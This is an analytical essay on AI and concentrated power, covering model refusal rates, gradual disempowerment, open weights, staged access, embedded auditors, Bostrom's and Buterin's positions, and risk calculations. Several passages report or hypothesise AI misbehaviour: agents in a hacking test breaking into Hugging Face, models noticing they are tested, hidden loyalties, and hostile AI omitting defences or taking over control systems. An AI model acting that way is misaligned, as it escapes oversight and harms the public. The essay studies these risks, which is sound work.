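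AI systems might also refuse to help, as the Soviet troops did. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests from users who wanted to take power from someone else. The models refused 23.6 per cent on average. The refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser would be an individual to 41.3 per cent when it would be a whole society. For these requests, the models showed no detectable extra reluctance to help users who were already dominant.

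The models were most cautious when the stakes were highest, but they still helped with more than half of the requests for help taking power from a society. Some of that help may have been harmless, because the requests did not mention any illegal methods. The models also answered single messages with their reasoning switched off, so they might behave differently in a real plot that lasted weeks. Refusals are a weak safeguard against the company that owns a model, because it can train them away and its employees often have access to versions with few restrictions.

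### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can take over these roles at lower cost, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

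In a hypothetical country, one insurer replaces its staff with AI, and its rivals follow because they cannot otherwise match its prices. The same happens in other industries. Income tax brings in less money, so the government relies on taxing AI companies, and ministers listen more to those companies than to voters. Strikes no longer stop anything important. When residents object to a data centre that will raise their electricity bills, they lose. Each of these decisions may have been legal, and sensible for the person who made it.

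Forethought points to a similar effect in resource-rich countries, where governments are often less accountable because their money comes from the resources and not from taxes. Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to defend it in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws can then favour further automation.

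Colleagues, police or soldiers might stop someone plotting a coup, and there is usually a moment when everyone can see that something is wrong. A gradual loss of human influence may have no plotter and no such moment, and even the people who run the companies might find that competition leaves them little choice. The two dangers can also call for different responses. Dividing AI among many rival owners makes a coup harder, but competition is one of the pressures on companies and governments to replace people with AI.

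Gradual disempowerment is still a prediction, and people would have time to react. While they can still vote, they could elect governments that tax AI companies heavily and share out the proceeds, or that reserve some decisions for humans. AI advisers might also help ordinary people understand and defend their interests. But a country that limited automation on its own could fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, so governments might hesitate unless other countries agreed to similar limits.

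## Ways to share access and check the controllers

Competition is an unreliable check on AI companies, so governments and researchers have looked for other checks. Some arrangements let more people use a strong model. Others let outsiders check what the model's owner does or whether its answers are right.

| Arrangement | What it guards against | Who stays in charge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
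| Open weights | An owner who withdraws, alters or monopolises a model | Whoever downloads it | Attackers get it too, permanently |
| Staged access | Attackers getting a capability before defenders are ready | The company | Some defenders are left out |
| Sharing among institutions | One group having a capability nobody else can match | Several institutions | More places from which it can leak |
| Auditors inside companies | Dangers that a company misses or hides | The company | The public cannot see all the evidence |
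| Results anyone can check | False answers | Nobody in particular | Few questions qualify |

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights shares it most completely, but any safety measure then has to withstand people who want to remove it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be a lasting safeguard. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Users can often train a model to stop refusing requests, but to teach it knowledge that was left out, they would need suitable material.

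But the loss was small. The previous Kimi had scored 33 per cent, so the filtered model kept about five sixths of the improvement. Much of its remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, since someone who understands how a program works can often see how to break it. Developers could hardly remove that skill without making the model useless to programmers, including those who repair flaws.

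Open weights also don't completely free users from the developer. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about American companies' reliance on Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use these models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise. The chairs called this reliance a security risk and said removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

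A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines can keep using it without China's permission. But the company may come to rely on the next version, and the downloaded model could contain a hidden loyalty or a slant towards the Chinese government. An American model would pose the same risks from a different developer. By Raschka's index, switching from the best Chinese open-weight model to the best American one in December 2026 would have put a company about 12 weeks behind in model progress, which seems a modest setback for a power grid but perhaps not for a start-up.

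### Staged access

*Staged access* means giving a capability first to vetted users, such as defenders, and to others later or never. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic judges the applications. In the earlier Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose the recipients itself, including some of the world's largest companies.

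Early access is valuable because the AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models catch up in hacking within 4 to 7 months. A hospital supplier that gets access three months late would have one to four months left to find flaws and get repairs installed, and repairs alone often take weeks or months.

Small defenders are at a disadvantage even if the criteria are fair. A clinic with one part-time technician may not know that it can apply, and would have little time to use the model if it were accepted. It can still benefit if the makers of its software have access, since one repair can protect every customer who installs it. But much of that software depends on volunteers. Project Glasswing gave many of them more reports than they could handle, so access without paid help is of limited use to them.

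A company that chooses who gets access might favour its own customers or turn away a researcher who has criticised it, and an outsider could not easily tell this from caution. Companies are mostly free to decide whom they supply, so a rejected applicant can normally do little except ask again or try a rival. Abuse would be harder if the company gave written reasons for its decisions and allowed appeals to an independent panel. A public list of recipients would also make abuse harder, because journalists could check it for patterns, but thieves could use it to choose whose accounts to steal.

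### Sharing capabilities among institutions

Forethought proposes that companies share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. Suppose a president's staff can use the best AI for hacking and legal strategy. If the legislature, the courts and the opposition can use it too, they can look for weak points in an emergency decree and for flaws in the army's robots before the president exploits them.

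The institutions have to be independent in practice, because five agencies whose heads the president can dismiss offer little more protection than one. The institutions also need computing power. An opposition party with the same model but a hundredth of the chips could examine one decree in the time the president's staff drafts a hundred.

Forethought applies the same idea to military AI, recommending that governments buy it from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If an army's robots came equally from three suppliers whose software had no flaws in common, a plotter who found one flaw could take over at most a third of them, and the rest could still intervene.

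Each additional institution that holds a model's weights is another place a spy could steal them from. An AI company can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting institutions use the model there. But the company could then cut off their access or read their questions, so a parliamentary committee might hesitate to use the company's model to plan an investigation of that company.

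Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but argues that no leader can remove all of them alone, and that people who never see a clear opportunity to seize power may never try. It also argues that even powerful people should want these limits now, while they do not know who would otherwise end up with the most power, but this argument is weaker once one of them is well ahead.

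### Auditors inside companies

Companies know things about their models that they cannot safely publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that evaluators need access during development, because seeing only the finished model is too late. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The cause arose much earlier in development. Some models also notice that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Apollo is not neutral, since it wants such access for itself, but early access also matters because a company leader who meant to misuse a model could do so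 long before its release.

Since October 2026, six METR employees have had access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Under earlier, stricter terms, Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed one of the company's internal documents for METR, though it removed nothing.

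METR learned more from a deeper assessment that autumn but could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than the one EconoTimes described. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they relied on redacted evidence.

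METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed on one point, concluding that the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The arrangement therefore allows some public disagreement, although readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

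That would matter less if auditors had settled methods. Accountants check a company's books against agreed rules, so two of them would usually reach the same answer. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody yet has such methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify, and that the evidence itself should be public. METR's experience supports her argument, because it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently.

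OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four assessors. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest current run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the company's tests for deception and manipulation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The table compares METR's October terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

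| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic decides, within preset categories | OpenAI can request them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
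| Other publishing terms | No veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lets the company ask assessors to delay publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce takes no payment and can publish which requests OpenAI refused.

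The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for anyone worried about exclusive access. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the unredacted findings, but the public will not. This secrecy is avoidable, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR published an assessment.

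*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank examiner represents a regulator with legal powers, while METR depends on Anthropic's permission. Although METR's published disagreement suggests that its staff are not simply deferential, METR can report a danger but cannot order the company to stop.

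The American government has so far relied on voluntary promises. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so companies may choose their auditors before those standards are settled. Anthropic also plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

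Better terms alone would not make these audits a check on a company's leaders. The OpenAI assessments are mostly about whether models disobey or deceive their developers, but a coup could use models that obey perfectly. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties, including audits of the training data and code, and security that even senior executives cannot bypass. An auditor could also ask who can use a version of the model without safeguards, and whether anyone else sees the records of its use.

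### Results that anyone can check

Outsiders can sometimes check an answer without inspecting the company that produced it. Websites and phones use elliptic-curve cryptography to sign messages and agree on secret keys. In several widely used American standards adopted in 2000, a public calculation turns a number called a *seed* into part of the equation that defines the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew.

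Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model worked out in October 2026, in under half an hour, that the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. People had been searching for a joke phrase because an NSA employee recalled that one was the source. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and explained it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

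Anyone with the recipe can run it and compare the output with the published seeds. A seed is 160 bits long, so it has about 10⁴⁸ possible values. Even if Claude had tried a billion starting times on each of a million versions of the generator, the chance of matching a given seed by luck would be less than one in 10³³. The match is therefore convincing even if the model is dishonest or Anthropic wanted a particular answer. The discovery makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible but does not completely rule one out, because the NSA could have run the generator repeatedly and kept the seeds it preferred.

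This worked because the question was precise, the data were public, and the answer was far easier to check than to find. Computer-checked proofs have the same advantage, and so do software flaws that a maintainer can reproduce. Community Notes has only part of this advantage, because rerunning the public scoring code confirms that a note was approved but not that it is accurate.

Calculation can't settle most public questions. Suppose a city asks an AI whether to limit rents. The effects depend on how landlords and builders respond over many years, and experts disagree about what happened in other places that limited rents. Residents also disagree about how to weigh lower rents for existing tenants against newcomers' difficulty in finding a flat.

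The city can make some of the answer checkable by asking for sources, calculations and forecasts with dates. A resident could confirm that each cited study exists and that the calculations are correct. But the answer could still leave out studies that contradict it, and a resident who did not know the subject would probably not notice.

The owner also decides which questions its AI investigates and which answers to publish. If a company's private model had found a real weakness in the curves, the company could have kept it secret, and outsiders would have had nothing to check.

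## Weighing the benefits against the risk of concentrated power

Sharing access to AI and auditing its owners can reduce the danger of concentrated control, but neither removes it, so societies still have to decide how much central control to accept in return for protection. The main positions differ over how easily future technologies will let a few people do enormous damage and whether an authority strong enough to stop them would be a worse danger.

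### Bostrom's case for stronger control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Atomic bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

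Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nobody can reliably settle the most dangerous conflicts between states. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

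Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. If it is true, general protection would require much stronger global governance and policing that stops almost every attempt at mass destruction. If one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and police who caught 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. If any of those eight could kill billions, even this level of policing would fail. Bostrom therefore imagines a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

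The remedy is the weakest part of the argument. Bostrom grants that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. Even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready to be switched on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use and showing each official only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball may not work, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. These are serious replies, but the proposed safeguards depend on the approving parties staying independent of a government that can watch them all.

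The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that he has never seen data showing that small groups can do more damage with bombs, germs or hacking than they used to. He also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. Bostrom's argument does not depend on a trend, since a black ball could arrive without one. But this also makes the hypothesis very hard to test, which is a good reason not to give anyone such sweeping powers on that basis alone. Bostrom says it may be prudent to start with partial measures, such as monitoring outbreaks, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and improving air filters.

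### Buterin's case for defence without a controller

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not find the right direction by itself. In *d/acc* he adds that free societies do best where defence is easy, and he uses democratic Switzerland, with its mountains, as a model. Where attack is easy, people face constant danger until somebody offers to protect them and then stays in charge permanently. Easier defence would therefore protect freedom as well as lives.

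Buterin responds to Bostrom that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that COVID-19 was airborne, and the possibility that government-funded research started the pandemic. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and may destroy humanity. He says that defenders should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less, because universal surveillance requires a dominant power to run it, and a hostile AI could take over a top-down defence and use it to attack.

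Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, also prefers armour but says it is sometimes unavailable. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, doubts that defences will be ready in time. He asks why nobody has already built an AI that can talk people out of delusions caused by chatbots. Weak demand for air filters supports his doubt.

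Abram Demski argues that armour may not protect people in the scenario, where the most capable AI systems are hostile and work together. People would rely on those same systems to design their defences, and the systems could leave out the ones that mattered. Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and treat an obvious omission by the AI as a warning. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what an omission meant. Buterin's approach therefore works best where several comparably strong AI systems exist and at least one is trustworthy.

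Another objection, which Buterin finds the most compelling, is that superhuman AI might arrive within a few years, before the defences are ready. He suggests two ways to gain time. Courts could hold people liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, governments could prepare to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would need signed approval from three international bodies every week to keep working. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

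He calls both measures stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. The chip scheme also brings back some central control, since any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI, including AI that runs defences. But a would-be dictator would have much less use for a power to stop everyone equally than for a capability nobody else has.

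In December 2026 Buterin applied the same reasoning to "Plan C", in which safety-minded AI laboratories try to get ahead of less trustworthy rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he thinks the plan could make those laboratories distrust one another. That seems plausible, because each might consider itself the only one safe enough to lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he wants international oversight and widely distributed defences instead.

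### One AI project or several

A government could also create a single leader by merging its country's AI projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The usual argument for merging AI projects is security. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them. But it would also be a more tempting target, so rivals such as China might attack it harder and sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit than several smaller projects combined. The effect on racing is also unclear. American companies would stop racing one another, but China might respond by speeding up.

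Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging would concentrate power. No rival company would have the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty, and the merged project would be closer to the president and have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. The government could require the project to share its models and accept checks, but the project might ignore these rules once it was powerful. Competition is a more dependable pressure, because companies have to sell good models to survive.

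Their best guess is that a single project would be worse, but they say this is very uncertain. They think good design matters more than the number of projects. The weakest part of their argument is the comparison of risks, which they have not modelled. They put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and someone who thinks it is much higher could reasonably prefer a single, tightly supervised project.

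A commenter on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* uses Bostrom's urn to argue that more projects mean more risk. Each project is another draw from the urn, and one dangerous AI could be enough for a catastrophe. A co-author replies that one success might be enough to prevent it. A project that learned to make its AI safe could share the method, or show other companies that their models were dangerous.

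Suppose each project has an independent 40 per cent chance of making its AI safe. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵), but the chance that at least one fails is 99 per cent (1 − 0.4⁵). The choice therefore depends on whether a safe AI can contain an unsafe one. The author expects that it can for the next few years, but says this could change once AI can design world-ending weapons. Companies also use similar methods and data, so their projects may succeed or fail together. Having five projects would then make little difference to safety but would still divide power.

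Some intermediate arrangements could keep several projects without letting one gain a large lead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell cheap access to nearly its best models, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Forethought has since compared projects led by the United Nations, one government, private companies or a coalition of countries. One version would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure, modeled on Intelsat, which began as an international consortium for communications satellites.

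### Resilience and institutional reform

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. They think this pace can change, and ask, for example, how regulators could speed up clinical trials. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but were still "normal" technologies in their sense.

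They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on keeping models away from attackers or on making every model behave well. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience the most neglected. They also want serious reform of institutions, which they consider an important source of stability.

This position is less convincing for attacks that institutions do not slow down. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks where success is easy to verify. Success at breaking into a computer is easy to verify, while persuading thousands of hospitals to update their software is open-ended. AI could therefore speed up attackers more than the institutions that protect people. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that this makes reform more urgent, but reform is also slow, and it is hardest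 where the people in charge benefit from the current arrangement.

They would also have less time if AI took over AI research and progress accelerated sharply. They plan to test for this regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote. That is some evidence against an imminent acceleration, but these models improve so quickly that the result may not hold for long.

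### Four questions to ask of a proposal

All these positions favour some protective technology, so a choice between them matters less for some proposals than for others. Four questions help to identify where it does matter:

1. *Would the benefit come anyway?* If a similar defence will exist in a year, a proposal should get credit for one year of protection, not for all the protection that follows.
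2. *Does the benefit need exclusive control?* The right comparison is with the best version that several parties could run or check, not with having no defence.
3. *Can people reverse the harm?* A city can remove a bad air filter, but it may be unable to remove a government that controls the army's robots.
4. *Who bears each risk?* A company may get the profit and prestige of a powerful tool while people who never agreed to it bear the danger.

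### An illustrative calculation

If a society faces a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. A centrally controlled defence that cuts the yearly chance to 0.7 per cent would lower the ten-year chance by 2.8 percentage points, to 6.8 per cent.

The defence also gives its controller power, which adds some risk of lasting tyranny. If people judge tyranny to be as bad as the catastrophe, the defence must add less than 2.8 points of that risk to be worth having. If they judge tyranny twice as bad, the limit is 1.4 points. In general, the limit is the gain divided by how many times worse they judge tyranny to be.

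The table shows how the limit changes with the answers to the first two questions, and with the starting estimate.

| Assumption | Limit if tyranny is equally bad | Limit if tyranny is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| An equally good defence without a central controller will arrive in three years | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A shared defence could already cut the yearly chance to 0.8% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
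| The yearly chance is really 0.1%, and the defence cuts it to 0.07% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The yearly chance is really 3%, and the defence cuts it to 2.1% | 7.1 | 3.6 |

The second and third rows show that a decent alternative can remove most of the justification for a central defence, even if the defence remains just as effective.

The last two rows show how much the result depends on guesswork. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and estimates of the risk of tyranny are no better. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions a proposal needs. The case for a central defence is weak if it is worthwhile only when catastrophe is very likely and whoever controls the defence is almost certainly honest.

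The two risks can also be linked, because a catastrophe might lead to tyranny, for instance if a government took emergency powers and kept them. If a quarter of catastrophes ended that way, reducing the risk of catastrophe by 2.8 points would also reduce the risk of tyranny by 0.7 points, and the limit would rise to 3.5. But the link can also count against the defence, because a catastrophe is most likely when AI is very powerful, which is also when control of a central AI system would be most useful to a dictator.

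Average failure rates also don't show that a central system can fail everywhere at once. Suppose ten regions each run their own defence, which has a 5 per cent chance of failing in an emergency, while a single shared system would have a 2 per cent chance. On average, the shared system leaves fewer regions unprotected (0.2 instead of 0.5). But it leaves all ten unprotected in 2 per cent of emergencies, whereas ten independent defences would almost never all fail together. If surviving regions could help the others recover, the separate defences might be safer despite failing more often. This advantage shrinks if all ten regions buy the same software, because one flaw could then disable every defence.

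Finally, the calculation treats the decision as permanent, although it may be better to wait and learn more. Suppose the central defence is equally likely to add 1 point or 5 points of tyranny risk, and two years of study would reveal which. Adopting it now adds an average of 3 points, slightly more than the 2.8-point gain, so refusing looks better. Waiting two years gives up about 0.6 points of protection, but lets the society adopt the defence only if it is the safer kind. The society then has a 50% chance of gaining about 1.2 points and otherwise does no worse than if it had refused, so waiting is the best choice, with an average gain of about 0.6 points. Bostrom's warning applies here, because waiting is a mistake if the danger will arrive before the study is finished. A society could instead adopt the defence with an expiry date, if someone independent of the controller can enforce that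 date.

### Three contrasting cases

The four questions give quite different answers for three of the tools that AI companies and researchers have proposed or built.

| | Cleaner indoor air | A restricted flaw-finding model | A dominant AI fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the benefit come anyway? | Slowly, because few buyers see the need | Probably within months, as open-weight models catch up | Mostly, from rival checkers |
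| Does it need exclusive control? | No | For a time, to give defenders a head start | No |
| Can people reverse the harm? | Yes, by removing the equipment | The company can widen access, but nobody can recall leaked weights | With difficulty, because users may not notice it |
| Who bears the risk? | Mainly building owners, who pay for it | Organisations without access, and their customers | Readers, and people it judges wrongly |

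Cleaner indoor air is the easiest case. Filters give nobody power over anybody else, so even a small benefit is enough to pass the test, though that would change if the equipment also recorded who was in the room. If filters lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe only from 1 to 0.95 per cent, the ten-year risk would still fall by almost half a percentage point. The remaining question is cost, since building owners pay while their visitors get much of the benefit. That is a good argument for public money or building standards. Bostrom and Buterin both support this kind of work, so it can go ahead without settling their disagreement.

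A restricted flaw-finding model is harder to judge because exclusive access helps defenders at first but could later help someone seize power. The restriction gives defenders a head start, so it should last only as long as they are using that time to find and repair flaws. Starting with restricted access makes sense because the company can lift the restriction later. But that choice stays open only if someone other than the company can insist on ending the restriction. One way to allow this would be to set an end date and require outside approval for any extension.

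Recent advances in cryptography have strengthened the case for longer restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that the American government and eight technology companies called for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers after these advances. He argues that unexpected AI abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Replacing encryption around the world takes much longer than repairing one program, so defenders might need a longer head start against attacks on encryption. But a plotter with exclusive access would also want a large and lasting lead. Companies could limit the longer restriction to the dangerous ability and accept closer outside supervision while it lasts.

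The case for a dominant AI fact-checker is the weakest, even if the fact-checker is good. Most of the benefit comes from accuracy, which several independent fact-checkers could also provide. A single service might be cheaper, and people who distrust each other's chatbots might accept its verdict. But several services could afford to write notes on popular posts, and a bridging algorithm could choose the notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Dominance therefore adds little benefit and can justify only a small extra risk.

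The risk may be substantial, because trust lock-in could make it hard to reverse. People who rely on one checker may never see the evidence that it is biased, and if a browser includes it by default, many of them will not have chosen it. Regulators could let the checker operate but require the browser to offer alternatives based on different models. If the dominant checker were the most accurate, some people would then switch to a worse one. Even so, a later owner could make the dominant checker less accurate, and independent rivals would be among the few ways for users to notice.
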